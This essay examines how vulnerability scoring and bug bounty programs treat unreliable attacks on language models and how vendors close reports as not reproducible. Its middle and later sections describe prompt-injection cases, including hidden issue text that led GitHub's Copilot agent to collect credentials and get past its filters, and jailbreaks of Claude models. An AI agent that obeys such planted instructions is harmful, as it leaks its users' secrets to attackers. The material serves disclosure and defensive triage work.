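OpenSSH is a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. In July 2024, the security company Qualys disclosed a race condition in it, a flaw that an attacker can exploit only with exact timing. According to Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), OpenSSH normally gives anyone who connects 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the server interrupts whatever it is doing to run a timeout routine. If the interruption comes while the server is rearranging its memory, an attacker can take complete control of the machine without a password.

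On a 32-bit version of Debian Linux, Qualys needed about 10,000 tries on average to hit the right moment. The server accepted 100 connections every two minutes, so this took three to four hours. Qualys also had to guess where a software library sat in memory and guessed right only half the time, which doubled the average to six to eight hours. About one try in 20,000 (0.005%) therefore gave the attacker control. But an attacker could make 72,000 tries in a day, enough for a 97% chance of success.

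A triager who tried this attack 100 times would have had about a 0.5% chance of seeing it work. Qualys had tested it only on virtual machines and had not finished a version for 64-bit systems, where it expected the attack to be much harder. The flaw still received an entry, CVE-2024-6387, in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists a score of 8.1 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, and The Stack reports 9.2 under version 4.0. Ubuntu and Debian released patches on the day of the announcement.

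### How CVSS scores attacks that need repeating

CVSS has always accounted for unreliable attacks. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, a page from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, quotes each version's wording. In the first version, a flaw had high complexity if attackers could exploit it only in "specific windows of time (a race condition)", and low complexity if it was "always exploitable". Microsoft's early Exploitability Index similarly separated flaws by whether exploits for them were likely to work consistently.

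Under version 3.1, complexity is Low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success" and High if success "cannot be accomplished at will", according to FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS. The OpenSSH flaw has High complexity. Tenable's *CVE-2023-7264* (2024) describes a flaw that has Low complexity but otherwise the same ratings, and that flaw scores 9.8. The OpenSSH flaw's unreliability therefore lowered its score by 1.7 points, which moved it from critical to high severity.

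The deduction would have been the same if the attack had worked once in 20 tries instead of once in 20,000. Complexity has only two values in version 3.1, and FIRST doesn't give a success rate that separates them. An attack that works 60% of the time could reasonably get either rating.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the old Attack Complexity category in two. Attack Complexity now covers only the defences an attacker has to get around, and explicitly excludes the number of attempts. Race conditions come under a new category, Attack Requirements, because the attacker "may need" to launch the attack several times against one target. The OpenSSH attack falls under both categories. Checkmarx, a security company, rates its Attack Requirements as Present because of the race. The guess about the memory location belongs under Attack Complexity, since operating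 systems shuffle memory to make attacks harder.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. The random choice of tokens is a normal part of running a model, so an attack that depends on it seems to fit Attack Requirements. If the attacker also has to word the email to get past a filter, that is a reason to rate Attack Complexity as High. The score doesn't distinguish a 30% success rate from a 2% one in either case.

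If an attack needs a particular configuration, FIRST tells CVSS scorers to assume that the system has it. They should therefore score the earlier example, an attack that depends on memory, for accounts with memory on. Each customer can later adjust the score for its own systems.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Qualys could point to the cause of the OpenSSH flaw. In October 2020, a developer reorganised the program's logging code and accidentally removed a safeguard added after a similar flaw was reported in 2006. Anyone can see the mistake by reading the code, without winning the race. The same evidence shows which versions are vulnerable, and engineers can check a fix by confirming that the safeguard is back.

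A language model has no equivalent line of code. Its tendency to follow a hidden instruction comes from its weights as a whole, so repeated attempts provide most of the evidence that the flaw exists. When an attack exploits a software race, its success rate mainly indicates how much effort it takes, but when an attack targets a model, the rate also helps prove that there is a flaw. A vendor that accepts reports of attacks with low success rates therefore has to ask for more evidence than OpenSSH's developers needed.

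Restoring the safeguard removed the race, but a fix for a language model may only make an attack succeed less often. After Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* If each attempt still had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A program with a 50% cutoff would treat this attack as fixed, whereas one that used success rate to set severity could lower the rating and keep the report open.

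Attackers may also differ in how many attempts they get. Someone attacking an OpenSSH server can keep trying on their chosen machine, but the sender of a malicious email may get only one attempt per victim.

### What Google meant by "probability"

Before Google opened its separate AI program in October 2025, it judged many AI reports under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which set the reward according to the attack's probability and impact.

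| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Google defined probability by what the attacker needed beforehand, such as the victim's ID or access to their device, and how likely the victim was to discover the attack. The definition doesn't include how often the model does what the attacker wants, although this system appears to grade attacks by success rate.

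Suppose a hidden instruction in an email steals a password 2% of the time, and the victim sees only an ordinary summary. The attacker needs no special access and the victim is unlikely to notice, so the attack seems to count as high probability under Google's definition. If its impact is also high, it could earn up to $13,337. If Google had counted a 2% success rate as low probability, the same attack would have earned $1,337.

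Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, as well as the number of users at risk. An attack that put millions of users at risk could therefore get a high rating even if it affected few of them.

### How success rate enters other AI ratings

In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injections mainly by their consequences. An attack that steals another user's data or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft says it also considers "ease of exploitation", which could include the success rate, but doesn't explain how.

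Microsoft uses reliability to decide eligibility for attacks that infer private information from a model's answers, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attack counts only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", which Microsoft doesn't quantify. Severity then depends on how sensitive the data is. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and only decides whether it is in scope.

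0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework also rates the severity of a jailbreak as a whole. 0DIN calculates this score, from 0 to 10, as follows:

10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × Q)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, S is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works, and Q is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average quality of 0.8 scores 6.95.

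The formula has no term for success rate, but the rate can still change the score. Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time on each of 31 models, and the tester counts a model as affected after one success. With one run per model, one or two models would count as affected on average. With 20 runs per model, about 20 would, which adds around 0.9 points through M alone. Two testers could therefore give the same jailbreak different scores because one made more attempts.

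0DIN pays according to severity, up to $500 for Low and up to $15,000 for Severe. Its program terms set a starting severity of Low to Medium for data theft through an application and High to Severe for running unauthorised code. These starting levels depend on the type of attack, not on how often it works.

The security organisation OWASP is developing a more general system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which initially focuses on AI agents. Resilient Cyber, written by a founding member of the project, says version 0.8 includes severity, exploitability factors and an online calculator. The description doesn't mention success rates, so it isn't clear whether an attack that works 2% of the time would get a different score from one that works 60% of the time.

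Anthropic's proposal of 30 June 2026 is the clearest example of using success rate to set severity. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of its four criteria is how easily someone can turn a jailbreak into an attack. A jailbreak scores low on this criterion if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works "on the first or second try". The other criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, and how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

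Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The draft describes ease of use in terms of human effort and skill, which may not match the number of attempts. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, a script can repeat it until it succeeds, without further human effort. This jailbreak should score nearly as high as one that works immediately if ease of use is judged by human effort, but much lower if it is judged by the number of retries.

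Reliability also affects the criterion for going beyond existing tools. Suppose a jailbroken model writes 50 attack programs and only one works. Anthropic would lower the score if the attacker needed expert knowledge to find the working one. An attacker who can test all 50 automatically has less need of an expert, so the low success rate may matter less.

Anthropic allows reviewers to raise the severity level that the criteria produce, but not to lower it. One reason to raise it is that a jailbreak produced an especially dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is "narrow or unreliable".

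The bug bounty platform Intigriti also wants programs to consider how often an attack works. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, argues that programs should reward the "severity, repeatability, and real-world exposure" of a harmful result, not only how clever the jailbreak is. Intigriti uses CVSS to rate security flaws such as data theft, and for harmful content it works out a separate severity table with each customer. Barlow doesn't say how much weight repeatability should have.

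### Two attacks under each design

Suppose one email makes an assistant add a line of advertising to its summary 60% of the time, and another makes it send the user's saved password to a stranger 2% of the time. A program that used only a 50% cutoff would accept the advertising attack and reject the password theft.

Real programs also consider harm. OpenAI's rule for prompt injection requires a 50% success rate and either a harmful action or a leak, so it would probably exclude both attacks. The password theft might still qualify under the exception for unreliable attacks with a high impact.

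The table compares the cutoffs with some graded systems. Its CVSS 3.1 ratings count the advertising as a minor change to data and the stolen password as a major loss of confidentiality, and both attacks require the user to ask for a summary. The Google rows assume that the program accepts both reports.

| Method | Advertising, 60% success | Stolen password, 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% cutoff alone | Accept | Reject |
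| OpenAI's 50% rule | Probably reject: too little harm | Reject, unless the exception applies |
| CVSS 3.1, Low complexity | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| CVSS 3.1, High complexity | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Google's old rules, as written | $1,337 | Up to $13,337 |
| Google's old rules, if probability meant success rate | $1,337 | $1,337 |

Under CVSS, the password theft scores higher than the advertising even if its attack complexity is rated High and the advertising's is rated Low. That ranking seems right. If assistants process 100,000 copies of each email, users will see about 60,000 advertisements and lose about 2,000 passwords, so the theft does more total harm as long as one stolen password is more than 30 times as harmful as one line of advertising.

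The last row shows how a graded system can go wrong. Google's table gives an unlikely attack with a high impact the same reward as a likely one with a low impact, so using success rate as the probability would make the advertising and the theft equal. Multiplying the CVSS score by the success rate would be worse, giving the advertising about 2.6 (4.3 × 0.6) and the theft 0.13 (6.5 × 0.02). CVSS scores aren't proportional to harm, so a flaw that scores 6.5 may be hundreds of times as damaging as one that scores 4.3.

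A scale with exponential steps avoids this problem. Anthropic intends each level of its draft scale to be several times as serious as the one below. Suppose a vendor used a similar scale for prompt injections, with each level five times as serious. Lowering an attack's success rate from 60% to 2% makes it 30 times less likely to work, which lowers its severity by about two levels. If a password theft that works 60% of the time belonged at level 4, the 2% version would drop to level 2, still above advertising at level 1.

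### Unstable ratings and extra work

Success rate can change while the flaw stays the same, which is one objection to using it to set severity. When Qualys first attacked an older version of OpenSSH, it never hit the right moment. It then found a way to get 24 chances from each connection and succeeded after about a month. Better timing cut the average time to succeed to about a week. A rating based on the early attempts would have been far too low.

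Success rates for attacks on language models can also change with each release, as they did for persuasion attacks between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The CVSS base score, however, is supposed to stay the same over time and between users. The success rate would fit better among the parts of the score that people can revise, recorded with a date, model version and configuration.

Raters may also disagree about whether an attack is reliable. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/09/2024* (2024), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), compares NVD's ratings with those of VulDB, another vulnerability database. VulDB rated the attack complexity of CVE-2024-1661 as High, but the NVD analyst found no race condition and rated it Low. For CVE-2024-36304, the submitter chose Low, but the NVD analyst identified a race condition and chose High. In each case, this choice alone changes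 the score by about 0.8 points. Both cases involved ordinary software, so the analysts did not have to interpret random model outputs.

Another objection is that a score with a decimal point looks more precise than the evidence behind it. The vendor could reduce this problem with broad bands, such as below 1%, 1 to 10%, and above 10%. The email attack that leaked a file in 3 of 10 attempts has a 95% interval from 11% to 60%, so ten attempts are enough to place it in the top band. Two successes in 100 attempts give an interval from about 0.6% to 7%, which is mostly in the middle band. Researchers and vendors may still argue about attacks near a boundary, but a mistake would change the reward, not whether the report counts.

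The vendor could also keep the factors separate instead of combining them into one number. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a scheme called SSVC, which sorts flaws by the answers to a few questions. For the OpenSSH flaw, GCVE (2024) records that a demonstration has been published, that the technical impact is total and that the attack isn't automatable. A vendor of language models could likewise list the success rate beside the impact for its engineers. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has replaced its CVSS-based rules for fixing flaws with SSVC, partly because CVSS doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw.

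The hardest objection to answer is that triage would take more work. Without a minimum success rate, researchers could report attacks that work once in 1,000 attempts. Triagers couldn't repeat each attack thousands of times, so the vendor would have to rely on the researcher's records and its own logs. It would also have to group reports of attacks that exploit the same weakness.

Low rewards would discourage some weak reports. Google's old rules paid nothing for attacks with both low probability and low impact, although researchers still got public credit. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 from anyone but doesn't pay for them. A flaw rated as minor can still get a public response. CERT/CC published a warning about two jailbreaks that affected products from several major AI companies,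 even though it described them as "of low severity on their own".

A vendor could also misuse a graded system by accepting a report of a serious flaw, rating it low because the attack rarely works, and never fixing it. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will face questions about credibility. The vendor could limit the risk by publishing how much it deducts for a low success rate and setting a minimum severity for harms such as stolen passwords. It should also judge the success rate over the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. By that standard, the OpenSSH attack's 0.005% chance of success on each try was no reason to rate it low, because its chance of success within a day was 97%.

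## Disputes over "could not reproduce" closures

A vendor that drops its minimum success rate can still reject a report of a real attack, because its staff must be convinced that the attack works. If they try it and it fails, they may close the report and leave the researcher to dispute the decision. Most of these disputes stay private. In two that became public, over GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, the vendor reopened the report and paid the researcher, although neither researcher published a success rate.

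### The GitHub Copilot report

GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a Copilot agent that proposes code changes when a user assigns it an issue, a written request attached to a project. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes hiding an instruction in an issue so that the agent would read it but a person viewing the page wouldn't see it. When someone assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent gathered four credentials from the machine it was working on and put them in its proposed change, where the attacker could read them.

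To guard against this, the agent filtered credentials out of the environment where it ran commands, scanned its changes for secrets, and restricted its internet connections. Guan got past all three protections and reported the attack through HackerOne.

GitHub closed the report as Informative. According to Guan, it said that the attack was "a known issue" that did not present a significant security risk, and that its staff "were unable to reproduce" it. Guan replied with part of the agent's code, which he had reconstructed from the compressed version in the product. It included the function that filters out credentials and the list of what it removes. He argued that this code proved GitHub had designed the agent to prevent such a leak. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties,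 then kept quiet*.

This account of the exchange comes from Guan, although he quotes GitHub's replies. He doesn't say how many attempts he or GitHub made, or whether both used the same version of the agent, so it's unclear whether GitHub's staff were unlucky, tested a different configuration or gave up after one try.

### What the code proved

Guan's attack worked only if the model followed the hidden instruction, which depends partly on chance, and the software then leaked the credentials, which probably happens the same way every time. A triager who makes only a few attempts may therefore see no leak, even if the software leaks every time the model follows the instruction.

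The code shows which credentials GitHub meant to protect and where the protection stopped, but not how often the model complies. It is therefore a strong reply to the claim that the leak was a known and minor issue, but only an indirect reply to the claim that staff could not reproduce it.

GitHub's choice of label also suggests that reproduction wasn't its main concern. It marked the report Informative, the label for reports that require no action. That fits its statement about the low risk better than either of its other reasons. Vendors on HackerOne normally mark a known flaw as a Duplicate.

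When GitHub resolved the report, it still called the leak "a known consequence of the current runtime design", but said the report had "sparked some great internal discussions" and presented the $500 as thanks. In the reply, as Guan quotes it, GitHub doesn't mention reproduction. The code probably persuaded GitHub that the leak deserved attention, but there is no sign that anyone there later saw the attack work. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub confirmed the finding, which could mean only that GitHub agreed that its software had the weakness.

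Press accounts disagree about the order of events. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub first called the flaw an "architectural limitation" and paid after reopening the report. Guan places that phrase in the final reply, which seems more likely because the passage he quotes also includes the award announcement.

GitHub's staff could have tested most of the attack without relying on chance by running the same commands by hand inside the agent's environment and checking whether the credentials came out. The only remaining question would have been how often the model follows a hidden instruction. The Next Web cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies, which found that every coding agent tested, including Copilot, was vulnerable to prompt injection. Attacks that adapted to the agent's defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Guan's attack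 may have worked less often, but a few failed attempts were a weak reason to assume that Copilot would usually refuse.

Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University used similar attacks on coding tools from Anthropic and Google, and the companies responded with different fixes. Google added warnings to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged, Guan told SecurityWeek. The warnings may make the model follow an attacker's instructions less often, so a triager who tried the old attack after the fix might fail to reproduce it, even though a reworded version could do the same damage. Anthropic blocked one tool the attack used. Guan thinks a modified attack would still work, but he didn't attempt a full bypass. In March, GitHub announced plans to limit which credentials an automated task can reach and where it can send data, according to Techzine. Those limits would reduce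 the damage even if the model followed the attacker's instructions every time.

Some other attacks on agents can be divided in the same way. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison lists flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed in August 2025. One was in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked the user to approve most commands but ran a small set without asking. Some commands in that set could send data to an outside server. A triager can confirm this from the list of pre-approved commands, even if the model ignores the malicious instruction during the test.

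Researchers can't always get this kind of evidence. Guan could examine Copilot's agent because he had a copy of its code, but nobody outside OpenAI can read the code on ChatGPT's servers. In a jailbreak, the harm is the model's answer, so there may be no faulty filter or permission to find. Researchers then have to rely on repeated attempts or the vendor's logs.

### A ChatGPT response that might have been another person's data

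In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, a July 2026 account on Bugcrowd, Uzonyi (2026) says he was using ChatGPT normally, without attacking anything, when a response included what looked like a stranger's medical information. The title of his report mentions prompt injection, but he now considers that label a mistake.

Bugcrowd's triage closed Uzonyi's first report as Not Reproducible. The reviewer said he had not provided enough information to replicate the finding and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi submitted a related report, insisting that the data was real, and the reviewers marked it as a duplicate. He then filed a third with "URGENT" in its title.

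Bugcrowd and OpenAI later reopened the report. According to Uzonyi's summary of the platform's records, they said a broader internal review had confirmed the underlying issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, rated it P1 (Bugcrowd's rating for critical flaws) and paid $2,000. Uzonyi says the evidence stayed the same and only the rigour of the review changed.

His account contradicts itself on whether OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user. The abstract says it did, but a later passage says OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the response contained personal or health information. The later passage is more specific and fits the rest of OpenAI's reported position, that Uzonyi had seen unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted that there was a flaw, without saying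 publicly whether a real person's records had leaked.

Uzonyi suggests two possible causes. ChatGPT's servers, which store temporary data to avoid repeating calculations, may have mixed up two users' data. Or a search through uploaded files may have included files that weren't his. He had no access to OpenAI's systems and didn't run repeated tests, so he can't tell which explanation is right, if either is.

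In both cases, the outcome would depend on both the request and what the servers were doing at that moment. Suppose the fault affects one conversation in 10 million. A triager who repeated Uzonyi's request 100 times would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing it, but a service that handled a billion conversations would mix up users' data about 100 times. A triager could not practically make enough attempts to find it.

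As an alternative, Uzonyi proposes that when a report alleges a leak of another person's data, someone with access to the vendor's records should check the alleged data against them before anyone closes the report. If a response contains a long passage from another user's file, one observation is enough to prove a leak. Uzonyi suspects that OpenAI did a similar check, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

The check has to be fairly strict, because a service with many millions of users will have many people with the same name or date of birth. A match on a name, a date and a diagnostic code together is much harder to explain as coincidence than a match on a name or date alone. If there is no match, the model probably invented the details, unless the vendor has already deleted the original. The search would also expose private records to whoever runs it, so only a few staff should have access.

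Uzonyi argues that specific, consistent details should count as evidence of a leak because a model would rarely invent them. This is the weakest part of his proposal, since he also points out that language models can produce highly specific text that is entirely made up, and they can easily write a fake medical record. The better argument for checking such reports is that the possible harm is severe and searching the records can settle the matter.

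### Similar replies with different causes

Joshua Rogers used Bugcrowd to report a flaw in ordinary software to the browser company Opera. The flaw let a user change the access rules of a group they didn't administer. His report listed the steps, and the outcome didn't depend on chance, but the report was closed with the words "we cannot reproduce this vulnerability". Rogers blames the way one of the steps was handled. This is only his account, but it illustrates how a triager can fail to reproduce a flaw that works every time.

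Vendors also use similar language to reject reports when they don't dispute that the attack works. In August 2025, the security company LayerX sent Perplexity two reports about its AI browser, Comet. Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025) describes the attack as a malicious link that gave LayerX access to applications connected to the browser. Perplexity replied that it was "unable to identify any security impact", according to *CommetJacking attack tricks Comet browser into stealing emails*. Perplexity was disputing the harm, so repeating the attack more times would not have answered its objection.

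The Copilot and ChatGPT closures mixed these objections. GitHub said it couldn't reproduce the attack and the risk was small, while the reviewer of the ChatGPT report asked for more information and proof of impact. If a vendor doesn't say which objection led it to close the report, a researcher may spend days measuring a success rate when the vendor wanted to know what the attacker would gain.

### How common these closures are

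Nobody seems to have published how many AI reports vendors closed as not reproducible, or how many of those they later reopened. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who sorted the reasons for rejection only for reports of leaked information, which made up 9.4% of the disclosed HackerOne reports they collected. Their "Technical Issues" category combines known bugs, false alarms and problems that reviewers couldn't reproduce, and they don't give the number of reports in it. Two of GitHub's three original reasons, that it already knew of the issue and that its staff couldn't reproduce it, would fall into that category.

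The collection is also unusual because it includes only public reports. About 14% of them are invalid, whereas more than 95% of reports to the curl project since 2025 have not described a confirmed vulnerability. A vendor has little reason to publish many mistaken reports, and closed reports of real attacks may be missing too. Private programs, which Zheng and colleagues didn't study, may also treat researchers differently.

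Even a larger collection would miss many mistaken closures if it recorded only the final outcome. The Copilot and ChatGPT reports both ended as Resolved, so they would look like ordinary successes. But Zheng and colleagues also collected the timeline of each report, including comments and status changes. Someone could count from these timelines how often a vendor closed a report, reopened it and then paid. That would give a minimum number of mistaken closures, since many researchers probably give up after the first rejection.

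A researcher's reputation may affect whether their report gets another look. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether reports were valid. Among the reports the model rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from researchers with high reputations and 31% of those from researchers with low ones. This could be favouritism, but researchers with high reputations probably submit more real flaws, so fair reviewers would also have accepted more of their reports.

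In one pair of reports, two researchers described the same weakness, in which a website can trick visitors into clicking a hidden button. One researcher had 8,342 reputation points, and the company that received the report fixed the flaw. The other had 44 points and reported to the Kubernetes software project, which marked the report Informative because the button didn't change anything sensitive. The sites were different, so Kubernetes may have been right.

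Automated review doesn't solve the problem either. Judging reports from their text, GPT-5 recognised only 28% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected about 9% of the valid ones. When Zheng and colleagues gave it similar past reports and the reasons for rejecting them, it recognised 86% of the invalid reports about leaked information, up from 29%. But GPT-5 didn't run the attacks, and a convincing report of an attack that never works can look exactly like a report of one that works 5% of the time.

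### Ways to settle a dispute

The best remedy depends on why the triager saw nothing.

| Reason for the failure | More attempts | Live session with the researcher | Check of the vendor's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack rarely works | Useful unless the success rate is very low | Useful if the attack works fairly often | Can confirm the original success |
| The triager has a different configuration | No use until the configuration changes | Likely to reveal the difference | Can reveal the difference |
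| The vendor has changed the product | No use on the new version | No use on the new version | Can confirm the original success |
| The researcher made a mistake | Can cast doubt on the report | Likely to expose the mistake | Can expose the mistake |

The simplest option is to ask the researcher for more attempts, but a vague request for details is hard to answer. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks for a short summary, clear steps with supporting evidence such as screenshots or terminal output, and an explanation of what an attacker can achieve. A report can include all of this without saying how often the attack works. If the triager writes that the attack failed ten times on a particular version with memory off, the researcher can look for a difference in configuration or send the records of a larger test. GitHub also warns that long reports slow triage, so the full records belong in an attachment.

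Vendors shouldn't ask for more attempts if each success could expose a real person's data. Uzonyi might have seen more medical records if he had made more attempts to strengthen his report. In a case like his, the vendor should search its own records or try to reproduce the fault with invented data in test accounts.

In a live session, the researcher and triager run the attack together. An hour allows 12 five-minute attempts. If the attack works 30% of the time, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one success. At 10% the chance is 72%, and at 2% it is only 22%. They can also alternate between the researcher's account and the triager's. If an attack that works 80% of the time elsewhere fails in all six attempts on the triager's account, the accounts almost certainly differ in some way that affects the attack.

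Live sessions take far more staff time than written replies, and some researchers prefer to stay anonymous. A platform whose analysts each handle about 90 reports a week couldn't offer a session for every closure, but it could reserve them for cases where the possible harm is serious and the researcher has already supplied records of both successful and failed attempts.

A separate "intermittent" status would let the vendor keep a report open without claiming to have confirmed or disproved the attack. The entry could list the number of attempts and successes by the researcher and by the vendor, the configurations they used, and the date of the next test. The researcher should not lose reputation points for this status, since the triager hasn't shown that the report is wrong.

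This status would also prevent a problem with duplicates. A duplicate on Bugcrowd takes on the state of the earlier report, so a better report of the same flaw can end up as Not Reproducible because the first was closed that way by mistake. Uzonyi's second report was marked as a duplicate like this before OpenAI accepted that the flaw was real. If the first report stayed open as "intermittent", new evidence could be added to it under the original submission date, and the first researcher wouldn't lose credit.

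But a vendor could leave inconvenient reports in this state indefinitely. It would help to set a deadline by which the vendor must accept the report or explain what evidence is still missing. The researcher should also be able to ask for a retest when the vendor releases another model.

In mediation, someone outside the dispute makes the decision, as an independent panel did for the reports on OLMo at the DEF CON conference. A mediator in the Copilot case could have asked GitHub to state whether it doubted the leak, the model's behaviour or the risk. But a mediator can't judge much from only the researcher's screenshots and the vendor's denial, so the vendor would have to share its logs and the number of attempts it made. A bug bounty platform could provide mediators, though researchers may doubt its neutrality because vendors are its customers.

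Publication lets other people examine the evidence, and it works best when they can check a claim without repeating the attack. The security company Wiz recently claimed that a Copilot feature had written a serious flaw into code belonging to the data company Snowflake. The news site The Register reported the claim, then corrected its story by midnight, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*. Wiz withdrew the main part of the claim after people checked it. The code was in a public repository, which probably made the claim easier to check.

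An intermittent attack is harder to check in public. Five reports of success from strangers don't establish a success rate, because an unknown number of other people may have tried the attack, failed and said nothing. The vendor may also have changed the product in the meantime. Attackers can use the details once they are public, so the researcher should give the vendor time to act before publishing them.

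Program rules can stop a researcher from publishing. When Uzonyi wrote his account, OpenAI had allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. He warned that publishing more without written approval would break the terms that protected him. The account now appears on Bugcrowd, without the prompts or any details that could identify the person whose data he may have seen.

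Guan published after all three companies had paid him and the dispute with GitHub was over. The Next Web reports that none of the companies had issued a public advisory or a CVE entry, so people running older versions of the tools might never learn that they were at risk.
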